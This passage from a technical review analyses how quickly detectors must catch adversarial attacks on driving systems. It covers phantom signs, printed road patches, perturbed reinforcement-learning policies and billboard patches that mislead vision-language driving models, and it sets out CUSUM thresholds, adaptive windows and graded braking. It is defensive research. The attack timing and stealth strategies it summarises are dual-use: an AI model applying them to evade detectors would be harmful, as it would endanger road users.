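The memory tests used genuine signs shown for at least a second, so they do not show whether a 125-millisecond phantom would enter a car's memory. If it did, a detector might still have time to act. All three cars that read speed limit signs displayed the new limit only as they passed the sign. At 20 m/s, a false sign 50 m ahead would therefore not change the display for 2.5 seconds.

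### Wrong steering for one step or for a second

The shortest successful attacks are against simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that played five Atari games. Altering what an agent saw at about 25% of the time steps did as much damage as altering every step. They chose steps at which the agent strongly preferred one action over another, for example when the ball was close to the paddle in Pong. They attacked fewer steps partly to avoid detection.

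Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, timed their attack by predicting how much harm an error would do a few steps later. In the driving simulator TORCS, altering a single step was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. The earlier timing method had to alter about 80 of the 400 steps in a run. It often struck on straight road, where the agent strongly preferred one action but an error did little harm. The new method tended to strike near corners, where the car was already unstable.

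A second method learned when to attack without being given a definition of danger. It needed one to five steps of attack against four simulated robots. At 4 milliseconds a step, five steps take 20 milliseconds, so a camera running at 20 frames a second would record at most one attacked frame.

The TORCS agent could choose any steering angle at each step, but production cars limit how quickly the steering can change. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose steering could move by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. At 45 mph (about 20 m/s), one fooled frame can therefore shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. An attack has to fool many frames in a row to push the car out of its lane.

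Sato and colleagues simulated the effect of printed road patches in 80 scenarios based on recorded drives. The attack pushed the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of them, after an average of about 0.9 seconds, while an attentive driver would take around 2.5 seconds to react. In a preliminary study, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the attack took at least 1.3 seconds. It succeeded 66% of the time with patches 12 m long and 100% of the time with patches 36 m long. A car travelling at 20 m/s drives over these patches in 0.6 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

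A detector has less than 0.9 seconds, because the car also needs time to recover. Subtracting 0.4 seconds of latency leaves about 10 frames. The car must then stop its sideways movement before it reaches the lane line. If the steering turns at a steady rate and the car has 0.735 m of room, the figure used for highways, the detector has about 5 frames. (This applies the 0.9-second average to a highway, although that average also includes local roads with less room.)

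A stricter steering limit would not add many frames. When the steering turns at a steady rate, the sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of time, so halving the rate lengthens the attack by only about a quarter. A stricter limit would also make it harder for the vehicle to steer around a real obstacle. Recognising the patch from further away could help more. In the researchers' driving simulator, the patch was visible from 50 m, which gives another 2.5 seconds at 20 m/s.

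The evidence from real vehicles is incomplete. Sato and colleagues fed false lane positions directly into the software of a real car. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking on. They tested printed patches only on a 1:12-scale miniature road.

### Patches that outlast a vote

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which describe the scene in words and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models in CARLA with patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard. The models recommended the attacker's chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with about 4% to 6% without a patch. The longest run of consecutive failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames on average.

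The researchers sampled these frames half a second apart, so the failures lasted roughly 3 to 4 seconds, or 60 to 80 video frames at 20 frames a second. These durations are approximate. At the stated speeds, the vehicle would reach each patch about 3.5 seconds after the patch came into view. That allows only 7 or 8 samples, but the paper reports 8 to 12 per run.

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement across three to five frames would fail because the errors last longer than that. They did not test such a filter, but their reasoning is mostly right if the vote is on the model's recommendations, since five identical mistakes in a row would pass a five-frame vote and the wrong action would only be delayed. However, a fifth of the runs with one model, Dolphins, never contained five failures in a row, so a five-frame vote would have blocked the unsafe action in those runs.

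A separate attack detector checks whether the frames look attacked rather than voting on whether to accelerate, so each further failure can add to its evidence. The study's crosswalk scenario provides enough data for a rough test, since Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of clean frames but only 21.2% of attacked ones. Suppose that a lidar reliably detects the pedestrian and that the detector checks whether the model's description omits the pedestrian. An omission is then about ten times as likely under attack, and each attacked frame provides about 1.5 nats of information on average.

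At two samples a second and one false alarm an hour, the delay law gives a detection delay of about six samples, or three seconds. The detector would eventually detect an error that had passed a vote. For the other two models, it would need between 10 and 11 samples, longer than the failures usually lasted.

The vehicle was travelling at 30 km/h, and the attack was most effective from about 25 m away. Braking at 6 m/s² and the usual latency leave 1.9 seconds to detect the attack, so even three seconds is too slow. Those 1.9 seconds cover 38 video frames but only three of these samples. A check at 20 frames a second would need about 7 frames if errors were independent, so it could finish well within the limit. Correlated errors would increase the number of frames needed.

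### A drift too small to notice

A gradual drift gives the detector more frames, but the attacker can make each one less suspicious. Suppose an attack steers a car travelling at 20 m/s slightly off course, and the score shifts by one standard deviation per degree of heading error. The next table uses the earlier lane width and steering assumptions, with one false alarm an hour.

| Heading error | Frames before the deadline | Shift in standard deviations | Average frames to alarm |
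|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 38 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.5° | 88 | 0.5 | 65 |
| 0.25° | 186 | 0.25 | 215 |

The detector would usually miss only the slowest drift, even though that drift gives it nearly five times as many frames as the fastest. Halving the heading error roughly doubles the time available but cuts the information per frame to a quarter, so the total information falls by about half.

A score based on the car's position in the lane does not have this weakness. The car must end up at the edge of the lane however slow the drift, and a slow drift keeps it off centre for longer. But the detector has to compare the position with a source the attacker does not control, such as a map matched to lidar data. If it takes the position from the same camera, both values may be wrong by the same amount.

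### How far the scores must shift

The next table shows how far apart clean and attacked scores must be for a detector to catch attacks of these durations. The third column gives the shift in scores at which the average delay roughly equals the number of usable frames, calculated from the delay law at 20 frames a second and one false alarm an hour. Many alarms can still come too late at that shift, so the last column gives the shift at which a moving sum over the same number of frames would catch about 95% of attacks.

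| Usable frames | Example | Shift from the delay law | Shift for about 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One altered step against a learned policy | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 2 | Phantom shown to the Mobileye 630 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | Tracker hijacking | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | Road patch, after allowing for recovery | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 | Phantom shown to the Tesla | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 40 | Crosswalk patch, or a one-degree drift | 0.75 | 0.9 |

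These figures are approximate. They assume normally distributed scores, independent noise and a steady shift, and the examples come from systems with different frame rates. Correlated noise raises the required shift, especially for long attacks. If half of the noise carries over from one frame to the next, the 40-frame shift in the third column rises from 0.75 to about 1.3.

An attack that lasts 2 frames needs about four times the shift of one that lasts 40. A detector can still catch a short attack, because some false objects look very different from real ones. GhostBusters, a countermeasure by Nassi and colleagues, uses four small neural networks to assess a detected object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera image. In their tests, it recognised 99.4% of phantoms with no false positives.

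The project page also gives an area under the curve of 0.99, so the detector rates a randomly chosen phantom as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real object 99% of the time. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their means are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, which is the shift the delay law requires with two usable frames.

But to keep false alarms to one an hour, the detector can wrongly flag only one clean frame in 72,000, and a score's overall accuracy is a poor guide to such unusual frames. Zero false positives in a test set doesn't prove that the detector meets this limit either. If it checked one object per frame and its errors were independent, 95% confidence would require three hours of clean video without a false positive. Checking a second frame may also add little if the networks make the same mistake on both.

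### Evidence after the attack stops

After a brief attack ends, clean frames soon cancel the evidence of it in CUSUM. Eight attacked frames with a shift of 1.5 raise the sum by 9 on average, which is below the threshold of 11.2, and eight clean frames then bring it back to about zero.

A detector can get more evidence from the vehicle's memory. After a tracker hijacking, the tracker may keep reporting the false car for two seconds, even though no new detection matches it and the lidar finds nothing there. A detector that compares the track with the lidar could examine about 40 frames instead of 3. If the vehicle is already braking for the false car and another car follows 20 m behind, 36 of these frames arrive before the deadline. Spatial memorization allows a similar check, because later images should show the remembered sign if it is real.

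Such mismatches also happen without an attack. A passing truck can hide a real car, which is why trackers keep lost objects, and it can also hide a remembered sign. The detector should therefore count a missing object as evidence of an attack only when it has a clear view of where the object should be.

The detector can also store the attacked images and examine them again with a slower, more accurate check. If the Tesla phantom disappears after 8 frames and the deadline falls at frame 36, the detector has 28 frames (1.4 seconds) left to run this check. The check cannot produce more attacked frames, but it may extract more information from each one. It is useful only if the vehicle can still cancel its response when the result arrives.

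Hiding attacks leave the detector less time to check more frames. The sudden reappearance of a hidden car close ahead is suspicious, but the vehicle may already be too close to stop. Altering a learned policy's input at a single step creates the same problem. Sun and colleagues found that the effect usually appeared a couple of steps later, when the inputs were clean again. At that point, the car needs to recover control whether or not the detector identifies the cause.

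## Raising sensitivity as the hazard gets closer

At 20 m/s, a vehicle has 58 frames to detect an attack that hides a stationary car 100 m ahead, but only 18 at 60 m and 3 at 45 m. Any fixed threshold either detects attacks too slowly near an obstacle or causes more false alarms than necessary on open road. The alternative is to change the sensitivity as the vehicle drives.

Using a lower threshold only when a hazard is close can prevent many false alarms, because their rate falls exponentially as the threshold rises. If a CUSUM's scores shift by one standard deviation under attack, each attacked frame adds 0.5 to the sum on average. A threshold of 9 then detects the attack in about 18 frames and allows up to 9 false alarms an hour. A threshold of 19 takes about 38 frames and allows at most one false alarm in about 2,500 hours. If the vehicle has only 18 frames to detect an attack for 1%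 of its driving time and at least 38 for the rest, switching between the two thresholds cuts the maximum from 9 false alarms an hour to about one every 11 hours.

### Adjusting the drift of a CUSUM

Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed such a detector for a car's numerical sensors, such as wheel speed and engine speed. A neural network learns from normal driving how these readings vary together, and predicts the next value of each. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the *residual*. At each step, the detector updates a CUSUM sum:

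new sum = max(0, old sum + |residual| − drift)

This version of CUSUM needs no model of the attack, unlike one built on likelihood ratios. The *drift* is an amount subtracted at every step so that ordinary prediction errors do not accumulate. A low drift lets small errors add up quickly, which shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms.

To choose the drift, the detector first estimates a deadline. The designer finds the fastest rise and fall of each sensor's value in recorded driving. On the road, the detector calculates how soon each value would enter a range defined as unsafe if it changed from its current reading at the fastest recorded rate. The shortest of these times is the deadline. For example, if speeds above 25 m/s are unsafe and the car's speed has never risen by more than 2.5 m/s each second, a car at 20 m/s has a deadline of 2 seconds. The designer has also measured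 the detection delay at each drift setting and stored the results in a lookup table. The detector uses this table to pick a drift that meets the deadline.

(The paper's formula for the future reading multiplies the current value by one plus the rate times the elapsed time. Since the paper defines the rate in units per second, the formula would put this car at 70 m/s after one second. A designer should add the change instead.)

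Akowuah and Kong tested the detector on about 2.5 hours of readings from one passenger car, recorded 20 times a second. They simulated 10-second attacks by editing the recordings.

| Simulated attack | Delay at drift 0.2 | At drift 0.5 | At drift 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed amount added to the reading | 0.30 s | 0.53 s | 1.40 s |
| 2. Reading replaced by a fixed value | 1.31 s | 1.98 s | 3.13 s |
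| 3. Error that grows gradually | 1.57 s | 2.09 s | 2.56 s |
| 4. True and false readings in alternation | 0.30 s | 0.52 s | 1.54 s |
| 5. Readings delayed by 10 seconds | 2.21 s | 2.48 s | 2.76 s |
| 6. Old readings replayed | 0.42 s | 2.24 s | 4.63 s |

For the first attack, raising the drift from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthens the delay from 0.30 to 1.40 seconds (6 to 28 samples). If a camera-based detector had the same delays, it could use a drift of 0.8 with the obstacle at 80 m, where it has 1.93 seconds to detect the attack. At 60 m, with 0.93 seconds, it would have to lower the drift to 0.6, which gave a delay of 0.70 seconds. At 45 m, none of these settings would detect the attack in time.

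However, the detector cannot identify which attack is under way. A lookup table based on the first attack would allow a drift of 0.8 at 80 m, but the fifth attack would then take 2.76 seconds to detect. Even at a drift of 0.2, the fifth attack takes longer than 1.93 seconds. A cautious designer would therefore fill the table with the longest delay at each drift and accept that some attacks will be detected too late at every setting.

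The paper's example of adaptation is also doubtful. According to its text, the detector catches the third attack within one second at a drift of 0.25 or less and in 1.8 seconds at 0.8, but its table gives 1.57 seconds at 0.2 and 2.56 at 0.8. The two sets of figures may come from different thresholds. In another experiment, the adaptive detector met a deadline that a fixed-window detector missed under all six attacks. But the fixed-window detector checked its total only at the end of each window and then reset it to zero, so a moving sum checked at every sample would have been a fairer comparison.

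Drift may not be the best setting to adjust. In a CUSUM for normally distributed scores, the drift corresponds to half the shift the test is designed to detect. Raising the drift therefore tunes the test to stronger attacks, and an attack whose residuals average less than the drift may never trigger the alarm. Akowuah and Kong found no missed attacks at drifts between 0.2 and 0.8, but found some above that range. Raising the threshold also slows the response to weak attacks, but evidence of them can still accumulate.

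A designer who adjusts the threshold can replace the lookup table with a formula. Das and Ganguly rearranged their bound on missed detections to give the number of attacked samples d that is enough to keep the chance of a miss below δ:

d ≥ (θh + ln(1/δ)) / c

Solving this for h gives the highest threshold that is guaranteed to meet a deadline of d frames. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve that shifts by two standard deviations during an attack, and at most 5% of attacks may be missed. A deadline of 18 frames then allows a threshold of about 15, which means more than 50 hours between false alarms on average. Twelve frames allow a threshold of about 7, which guarantees an average of only about a minute between false alarms. With 6 frames, the highest guaranteed threshold is about zero. The bound is conservative, so a threshold set by simulation could be higher.

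### Matching the window to the deadline

*Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of the system's physics to calculate the deadline. The model calculates the next state from the current state, the command sent to the actuators and a limited random disturbance. It determines the *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in after a given number of steps, under any command the actuators can carry out.

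The exact set takes a lot of computation, so the method uses a box that is certain to contain it. It calculates the box for one step ahead, then two, and so on until the box touches an unsafe state. The deadline is the last step before that happens. Because the box is larger than the exact set, the deadline may be earlier than necessary, but not later if the model and its limits are right.

This worst-case approach shortens the deadlines in the driving examples. Suppose false readings could make the vehicle accelerate at up to 2 m/s² towards the obstacle 80 m ahead. It would cover the distance faster and need more room to stop, so the detector would have 26 frames instead of 38. That figure includes the braking distance and latency. If the designer counts only the collision as unsafe, an alarm at the deadline comes too late to help. CPS-VO's project description *Collaborative Research* therefore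 adds a separate deadline for recovery.

The starting point of the deadline calculation also matters, because the attacker may have falsified the current reading. Zhang and colleagues' detector averages the residuals over a window of recent steps and treats every reading in that window as suspect. A reading counts as trusted once it has left the window without an alarm. The calculation starts from the newest trusted reading, so some of the time has already passed. If that reading is 10 frames old, only 16 of the 26 frames remain.

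The detector then sets the window length to the deadline and keeps the alarm threshold fixed, so false alarms become more frequent as the window shrinks. With the normally distributed scores used earlier and a threshold of 1, a 20-frame average exceeds the threshold on a clean frame about once every 3.6 hours, but a five-frame average does so about 900 times an hour.

Shrinking the window could make the detector miss an attack. Suppose 8 attacked frames with an average score of 2 lie among 32 clean frames with an average of zero. The 40-frame average is only 0.4, so the detector raises no alarm. If the window now shrinks to the latest ten frames, the attacked frames may fall outside it and be trusted without further testing. The method therefore goes back and applies the shorter window at each skipped step. A ten-frame window that contains all 8 attacked frames has an average of 1.6, which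 triggers the alarm. This recheck tests many windows at once, so it probably also causes more false alarms. No recheck is necessary when the window grows.

The window also needs a maximum length, because a long average dilutes a short attack. When simulated attacks lasted 15 steps, a 35-step window missed none of 100 attacks and a 40-step window missed 3. Das and colleagues also expect a long window to react slowly, and even to miss some attacks that do immediate harm.

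Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on five simulated control systems under three attacks, with 100 runs of each combination. A *bias attack* replaced the readings with false values, a *delay attack* held them back, and a *replay attack* repeated old ones. The simulated sensors output a few numbers, such as an angle or a current, rather than driving video. The next table shows some of the results.

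| System and attack | Deadline misses, fixed window | Deadline misses, adaptive | Runs with excessive false alarms, fixed | Runs with excessive false alarms, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch, bias | 96 | 0 | 42 | 73 |
| Vehicle turning, bias | 34 | 0 | 5 | 71 |
| Vehicle turning, delay | 100 | 76 | 0 | 13 |
| Vehicle turning, replay | 36 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| Motor position, delay | 89 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
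| Quadrotor, bias | 99 | 7 | 55 | 73 |

Over all 1,500 runs, the adaptive window reduced deadline misses from 1,132 to 96, but the number of runs with excessive false alarms rose from 224 to 478. The adaptive detector met every deadline in 11 of the 15 combinations. False alarms counted as excessive only if their rate in a run was above 10%, which is 7,200 an hour at 20 frames a second.

The 76 misses for the turning vehicle show that a short window does not help if the residuals stay small. Zhang and colleagues attribute the adaptive detector's misses to attacks with a negligible effect on the system, and give the three misses for the motor as an example. They do not discuss the 76 separately, but these might have occurred because a delayed reading of a nearly constant speed looks almost the same as a current one.

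They also tested the detectors on a small remote-controlled car travelling at 4 m/s. The attack added 2.5 m/s to the measured speed, so the cruise control would slow the car towards 1.5 m/s, below the lower safety limit of 2 m/s. The adaptive detector raised an alarm one step after the attack began, while a detector with a fixed 30-step window raised one only after the car had reached an unsafe speed.

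*Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS* (Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong, 2023) combines a variable window with a simpler deadline estimate. A standard statistical model (ARIMA) forecasts each sensor's readings, and the deadline is when a forecast first enters the unsafe range. A lookup table then gives the window length. This takes much less computation than some data-driven reachability methods, one of which needed 39 minutes for a single experiment. But the forecast gives the most likely readings, not the worst possible ones, so an attack that makes the vehicle deviate from the forecast could cause harm before the estimated deadline.

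In a test on recorded car data, the attack began at 10 seconds and the deadline was at 16 seconds. The variable-window detector raised its alarm at 11 seconds with one window length and at 15 seconds with another, while the fixed-window detector always raised it at 17.5 seconds. The paper reports these figures as detection delays, but they appear to be clock times, which would make the actual delays 1, 5 and 7.5 seconds.

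### An attacker who knows the schedule

An attacker who knows when a detector is less sensitive can attack then. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game. The defender announces a threshold for every hour of the day, and the attacker picks the start time that maximizes the damage done before detection. The defender's loss is that damage plus the costs of investigating false alarms and changing the threshold.

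Their algorithm sets a limit on the damage and finds the thresholds with the lowest loss that keep every possible attack within it. It repeats this for each possible limit and chooses the schedule with the lowest total loss. They applied it to a water network in which an undetected attack does more damage when demand is high. The best fixed threshold had a detection delay of 6 hours and a loss of 181.86. The best varying schedule allowed a delay of 23 hours during the first 11 hours of the day, but only 1 hour from hour 12 to hour 15. Its loss was 138.88, about 24% lower, and the damage from the worst attack fell from 99 to 39. The advantage shrank as each threshold change added more to the loss, and disappeared once each change added 45 or more.

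The long delays early in the day were acceptable because an attack that began then would still be under way when the threshold dropped at hour 12. A vehicle could benefit in the same way. If an attack begins on open road and continues, its evidence stays in the CUSUM statistic, and lowering the threshold near an obstacle may set off the alarm immediately. Changing the threshold in software also takes almost no effort. However, the water network's operator knows the daily pattern of demand in advance, whereas a vehicle has to work out its deadlines from sensor data.

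### Finding states that leave time in reserve

The methods described so far change how quickly the detector responds, but some attacks may never set it off. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) defines a stealthy attack as one that pushes a system out of its safe states while keeping the residuals within the detector's limits. In *Fail-Safe*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues look for the states from which such an attack would take at least a set time to cause danger.

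The designer assumes that the attacker knows the system, its controller and the detector's settings. For a given starting state, an optimisation program finds the false readings that would bring the system closest to danger within the period without raising an alarm. If this worst attack cannot bring the system to an unsafe state, the starting state is *conditionally safe*. A binary search then finds the boundary of the conditionally safe region. The designer does all this in advance. The computation took under 90 seconds per variable for the largest system tested, which had 12 state variables.

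The running system raises a yellow alert whenever it leaves the region, and the ordinary detector raises a red alert when it finds signs of an attack. A yellow alert means only that an undetected attack could now cause danger within the period. In a simulation of a turning vehicle, the unsafe limit was a speed difference of 1.26 m/s between two motors. The region ended at 1 m/s, and the worst attack from outside the region took 22 steps, or 0.44 seconds, to reach its greatest effect, which is enough time for 8 frames at 20 frames a second.

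The method was efficient for the four linear systems tested, but Liu and colleagues give no guarantee for non-linear systems, where the worst attack may not be easy to find from the equations. The method also assumes that the starting state can be trusted. For a vehicle at 20 m/s approaching a stationary car, a two-second region would begin about 81 m away, made up of 40 m for two seconds of travel, 33 m for braking and 8 m for latency. But the vehicle can determine whether it is inside that region only if it has the car's correct position.

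### When a hiding attack makes the road look clear

A hiding attack removes the object whose distance should set the deadline. Suppose it hides a stationary car 60 m ahead, and the nearest object that perception still reports is 100 m away. The true deadline for a full stop is 18 frames, but the detector calculates 58, so the adaptive CUSUM raises its threshold to 29. If scores shift by one standard deviation, the alarm then takes about 58 frames, by which time the vehicle is 2 m from the hidden car. A fixed threshold set for one false alarm an hour would trigger the alarm after about 22 frames, too late for a full stop but early enough to brake hard before the impact.

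None of these studies tested an attack that hides an object from a camera. Akowuah and colleagues exclude attacks on computer vision, and they concede that their detector may sometimes use a wrong deadline because the best estimates are only approximate. We can therefore only infer from the designs how an adaptive detector would perform against a hiding attack and how well any remedy would work.

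Numerical sensors have the same weakness. Akowuah and Kong describe an attack that makes a speed sensor read too low, so that cruise control accelerates towards the car in front. Their deadline estimate starts from the current reading, so if that reading is the false speed, the detector would overestimate the time left. A phantom attack would have the opposite effect, because the false object shortens the deadline and makes the detector more sensitive, which helps to catch the phantom. But an attacker could also use harmless phantoms to keep the detector at its most sensitive setting and cause more false alarms.

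*Trusted past states* are a good remedy when the vehicle saw the object before the attack began. Suppose a car 30 m ahead, travelling at the same 20 m/s, vanishes from perception. Even though the road now looks clear, the detector can assume that the car is still there and has started to brake hard, and keep the resulting deadline of 22 frames. This does little harm if the car really has left the lane. With a shift of one, the detector lowers its threshold to 11 for 22 frames, and the chance of a false alarm during that time is at most about 1 in 2,700.

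Past states don't help if a patch has hidden the car from the beginning, because no earlier state contains it. The rule for trusting past states can also fail. In the design of Zhang and colleagues, a reading becomes trusted when it leaves the window without an alarm, so if an attack stays below the threshold for a full window, its false readings become the starting point for later deadlines.

An independent sensor can reveal an object that was hidden from the start. If the camera reports a clear road but lidar detects a car at 60 m, the detector should use the shorter deadline of 18 frames, even if it can't tell which sensor is wrong. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) proves that when groups of sensors give incompatible estimates of a system's state, at least one sensor is compromised, though it may not be possible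 to tell which. The proof assumes that each group can determine the state by itself. A lidar and a camera may not meet that condition for a distant object, since either may miss it even without an attack.

However, always using the shortest distance makes the detector sensitive to every stray lidar return. The remedy also does not work at all if an attacker can hide the car from both sensors.

Without such a sensor, the designer has to make a worst-case assumption about unseen objects. A useful one is that a stationary object, hidden from the start, enters the sensors' range at its far edge, since assuming that it could be anywhere ahead would reduce the deadline to zero at all times. If the camera can normally detect a car at 100 m and the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, the detector has 58 frames from the moment the object enters that range, even if the road looks clear. This deadline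 depends only on the vehicle's speed and the camera's range in current conditions. The speed can be measured at the wheels, which an attack on the camera image does not directly affect.

The detector's threshold should therefore never be higher than this deadline allows, and there is little reason to set it even that high. For a shift of one, a false alarm rate of one per 1,000 hours means a detection delay of about 36 frames, and a longer delay would only make rare false alarms rarer. With the threshold capped at that level, the detector would, on average, detect a car hidden from 100 m onwards with 22 frames to spare. The cap would still be too high for a car that comes into range at 60 m, perhaps from behind a bend, because the true deadline is then 18 frames.

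This margin shrinks quickly as speed increases. A range of 100 m leaves 30 frames at 25 m/s but only 8 at 30 m/s. To raise the alarm in 8 frames on average, the same CUSUM would need a threshold of 4, which guarantees only that false alarms are at least about 3 seconds apart on average.

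## Responding before the evidence is complete

Because a false alarm does less harm when the response is mild, a designer can set two thresholds on the same CUSUM statistic. When the statistic passes the lower threshold, the vehicle takes a mild, reversible step, such as slowing gently, leaving a longer gap or querying another sensor. When it passes the higher threshold, the vehicle brakes hard or hands control to a person.

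CUSUM's average delay is roughly proportional to its threshold, so halving the threshold roughly halves the wait.

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) proposes staged responses to camera faults. A neural network rates the severity of 12 faults in each image, such as fog, glare or a blocked lens, and combines the ratings into a health score between 0 and 1. Below 0.9, the vehicle can leave a longer gap or check another sensor. Below 0.6, it can alert the driver, hand over control or begin a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over and stopping. More dangerous faults have larger weights, so a blocked lens with a severity of 0.25 lowers the score to 0.59, while darkened image corners of the same severity lower it only to 0.80. Aher tested whether the score fell before an object detector failed, but no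 vehicle carried out the responses, and the faults were natural rather than caused by attacks.

### What gentle slowing gains

Suppose an attack hides a stationary car 50 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. Ignoring latency, the vehicle can hold that speed for 0.83 seconds before it must brake at 6 m/s², which gives the detector 16 frames.

If the vehicle instead slows at a gentle rate b from the outset, then after t seconds it has covered vt − bt²/2 metres and its speed is v − bt. Hard braking at rate a must start when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance from that lower speed:

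d − (vt − bt²/2) = (v − bt)² / (2a)

This rearranges to:

vt − bt²/2 = (d − v²/(2a)) / (1 − b/a)

The left side is the distance the vehicle can cover before hard braking. Without slowing, that is 16.7 m. With b at 2 m/s², a third of the hard braking rate, it rises to 25 m, because the gentle braking has already done part of the work of stopping. The equation becomes 20t − t² = 25, so t is 1.34 seconds and the detector has 26 frames. (With the earlier 0.4 seconds of latency before either kind of braking takes effect, the figures would be 8 and 13.)

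Slowing adds more frames when there is more time to begin with. With the obstacle at 80 m, it raises the number of frames from 46 to 90, but at 35 m only from 1 to 2.

In practice, the vehicle starts slowing only once the sum reaches the lower threshold. Suppose scores shift by 1.5 standard deviations under attack, so each attacked frame adds 1.125 to the sum on average. A hard-braking threshold of 18 guarantees an average of at least 900 hours between false alarms, but the sum takes about 16 frames to reach it. If the vehicle stays at full speed until then, about half of the alarms come too late. With a lower threshold of 9, the vehicle starts slowing after about 8 frames, which moves the deadline to frame 21. Roughly three quarters of the alarms then come in time, allowing for the fact that weak early evidence also delays the slowing. The lower threshold also causes needless slowings, at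 most 9 an hour on average and about two by the standard approximations.

A detector can decide many cases from a few frames. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) simulated a half-metre-long car crossing traffic at 3 m/s. The car's controller plans a path subject to a constraint for each obstacle, and they used the effort needed to satisfy these constraints as a warning signal. They compared this signal with 15 geometric warnings, such as time to collision, and counted an alarm as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent a collision.

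Of the 309 collisions that braking could have prevented, the new signal warned in time for 213 and the geometric warnings for 146. In 85 cases only the new signal was in time, and when the researchers reran these with full braking from the alarm, the car avoided 82 collisions. In another 78 cases both were too late, but the better alarm missed the deadline by a median of only 0.05 seconds, or one control step. Slowing slightly beforehand might have provided that extra time, though the researchers did not test this.

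The geometric warnings did better at giving more than about half a second's notice. A designer could use them to start gentle slowing and use the controller's effort to trigger hard braking. The comparison covered ordinary traffic conflicts with no attacker, and both kinds of warning were allowed false alarms in up to 10% of harmless scenarios.

### When slowing is what the attacker wants

Slowing down is a good first step when an attacker hides a real obstacle, but when the obstacle is a phantom, slowing is a mild form of the harm the attacker wants. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested both attacks in the CARLA simulator, on vehicles that share perception data by radio. When the attacker shifted a neighbouring car into the victim's lane in the shared data, the victim braked on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, in a second.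 When the attacker shifted a stopped car out of the lane in the data, the victim failed to brake, and in the worst case it was still travelling at 22 km/h with a time to collision of 0.1 seconds.

The detector in that study flagged the attack in all 22 runs, but an alarm alone does not determine the right response. Slowing at 2 m/s² reduces speed by 7.2 km/h in one second, so if the vehicle slowed automatically after every alarm, a phantom attacker would still cause more than 60% of the speed loss that the undefended vehicle suffered.

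The damage from an unnecessary stop depends on the traffic behind. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to create false lidar obstacles in front of a real automated vehicle. The vehicle sometimes stopped so abruptly that it would probably have caused a rear-end collision in traffic.

If the driver behind copies the braking 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 1.5 seconds times the speed lost. The table compares this reduction in the gap with the benefit for the obstacle at 50 m, again without latency. The last column applies if the object turns out to be a phantom and the vehicle stops slowing at the deadline.

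| Slowing from the outset | Frames before hard braking | Speed at that point | Gap lost to the car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 20.0 m/s | 0 m |
| 1 m/s² | 20 | 19.0 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 26 | 17.3 m/s | 4.0 m |
| 3 m/s² | 39 | 14.1 m/s | 8.8 m |

If slowing down shortens the gap to the car behind by 4 m, a car following at 20 m still has 16 m, but one following at 5 m has only 1 m. The vehicle should therefore slow less, or not at all, when another car is following very closely.

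If the obstacle is real, early slowing also protects the car behind, because its driver sees the brake lights before the hard braking begins. Without that warning, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs a 30 m gap to stop safely. If the warning lets the driver react to the hard braking in 0.75 seconds, 21 m is enough.

US rules give some idea of how much needless braking is acceptable. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires that a false activation add less than 0.25 g (about 2.45 m/s²) of braking. Slowing at 2 m/s² stays below that limit. However, the limit applies only in specified tests, such as driving over a steel plate, and staying below it does not make repeated slowing on a motorway safe.

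Some early responses don't help a phantom attacker. The vehicle can save the suspicious images, compare them with the lidar data, or build up slight pressure in the brakes so that they respond faster. If the added pressure halved the 0.4-second build-up assumed earlier, it would save 0.1 seconds, or two frames, without slowing the vehicle.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a larger version of such a check, in which monitors watch the vehicle's AI-based perception and can switch to a separate path that uses conventional algorithms. But a second check is useful only if the attack has not affected it too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the decision to act and the fallback. *SoK* (2026), another survey, simulated a combined infrared laser and lidar attack meant to defeat systems that merge several sensors.

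### A graded response tested on phantoms

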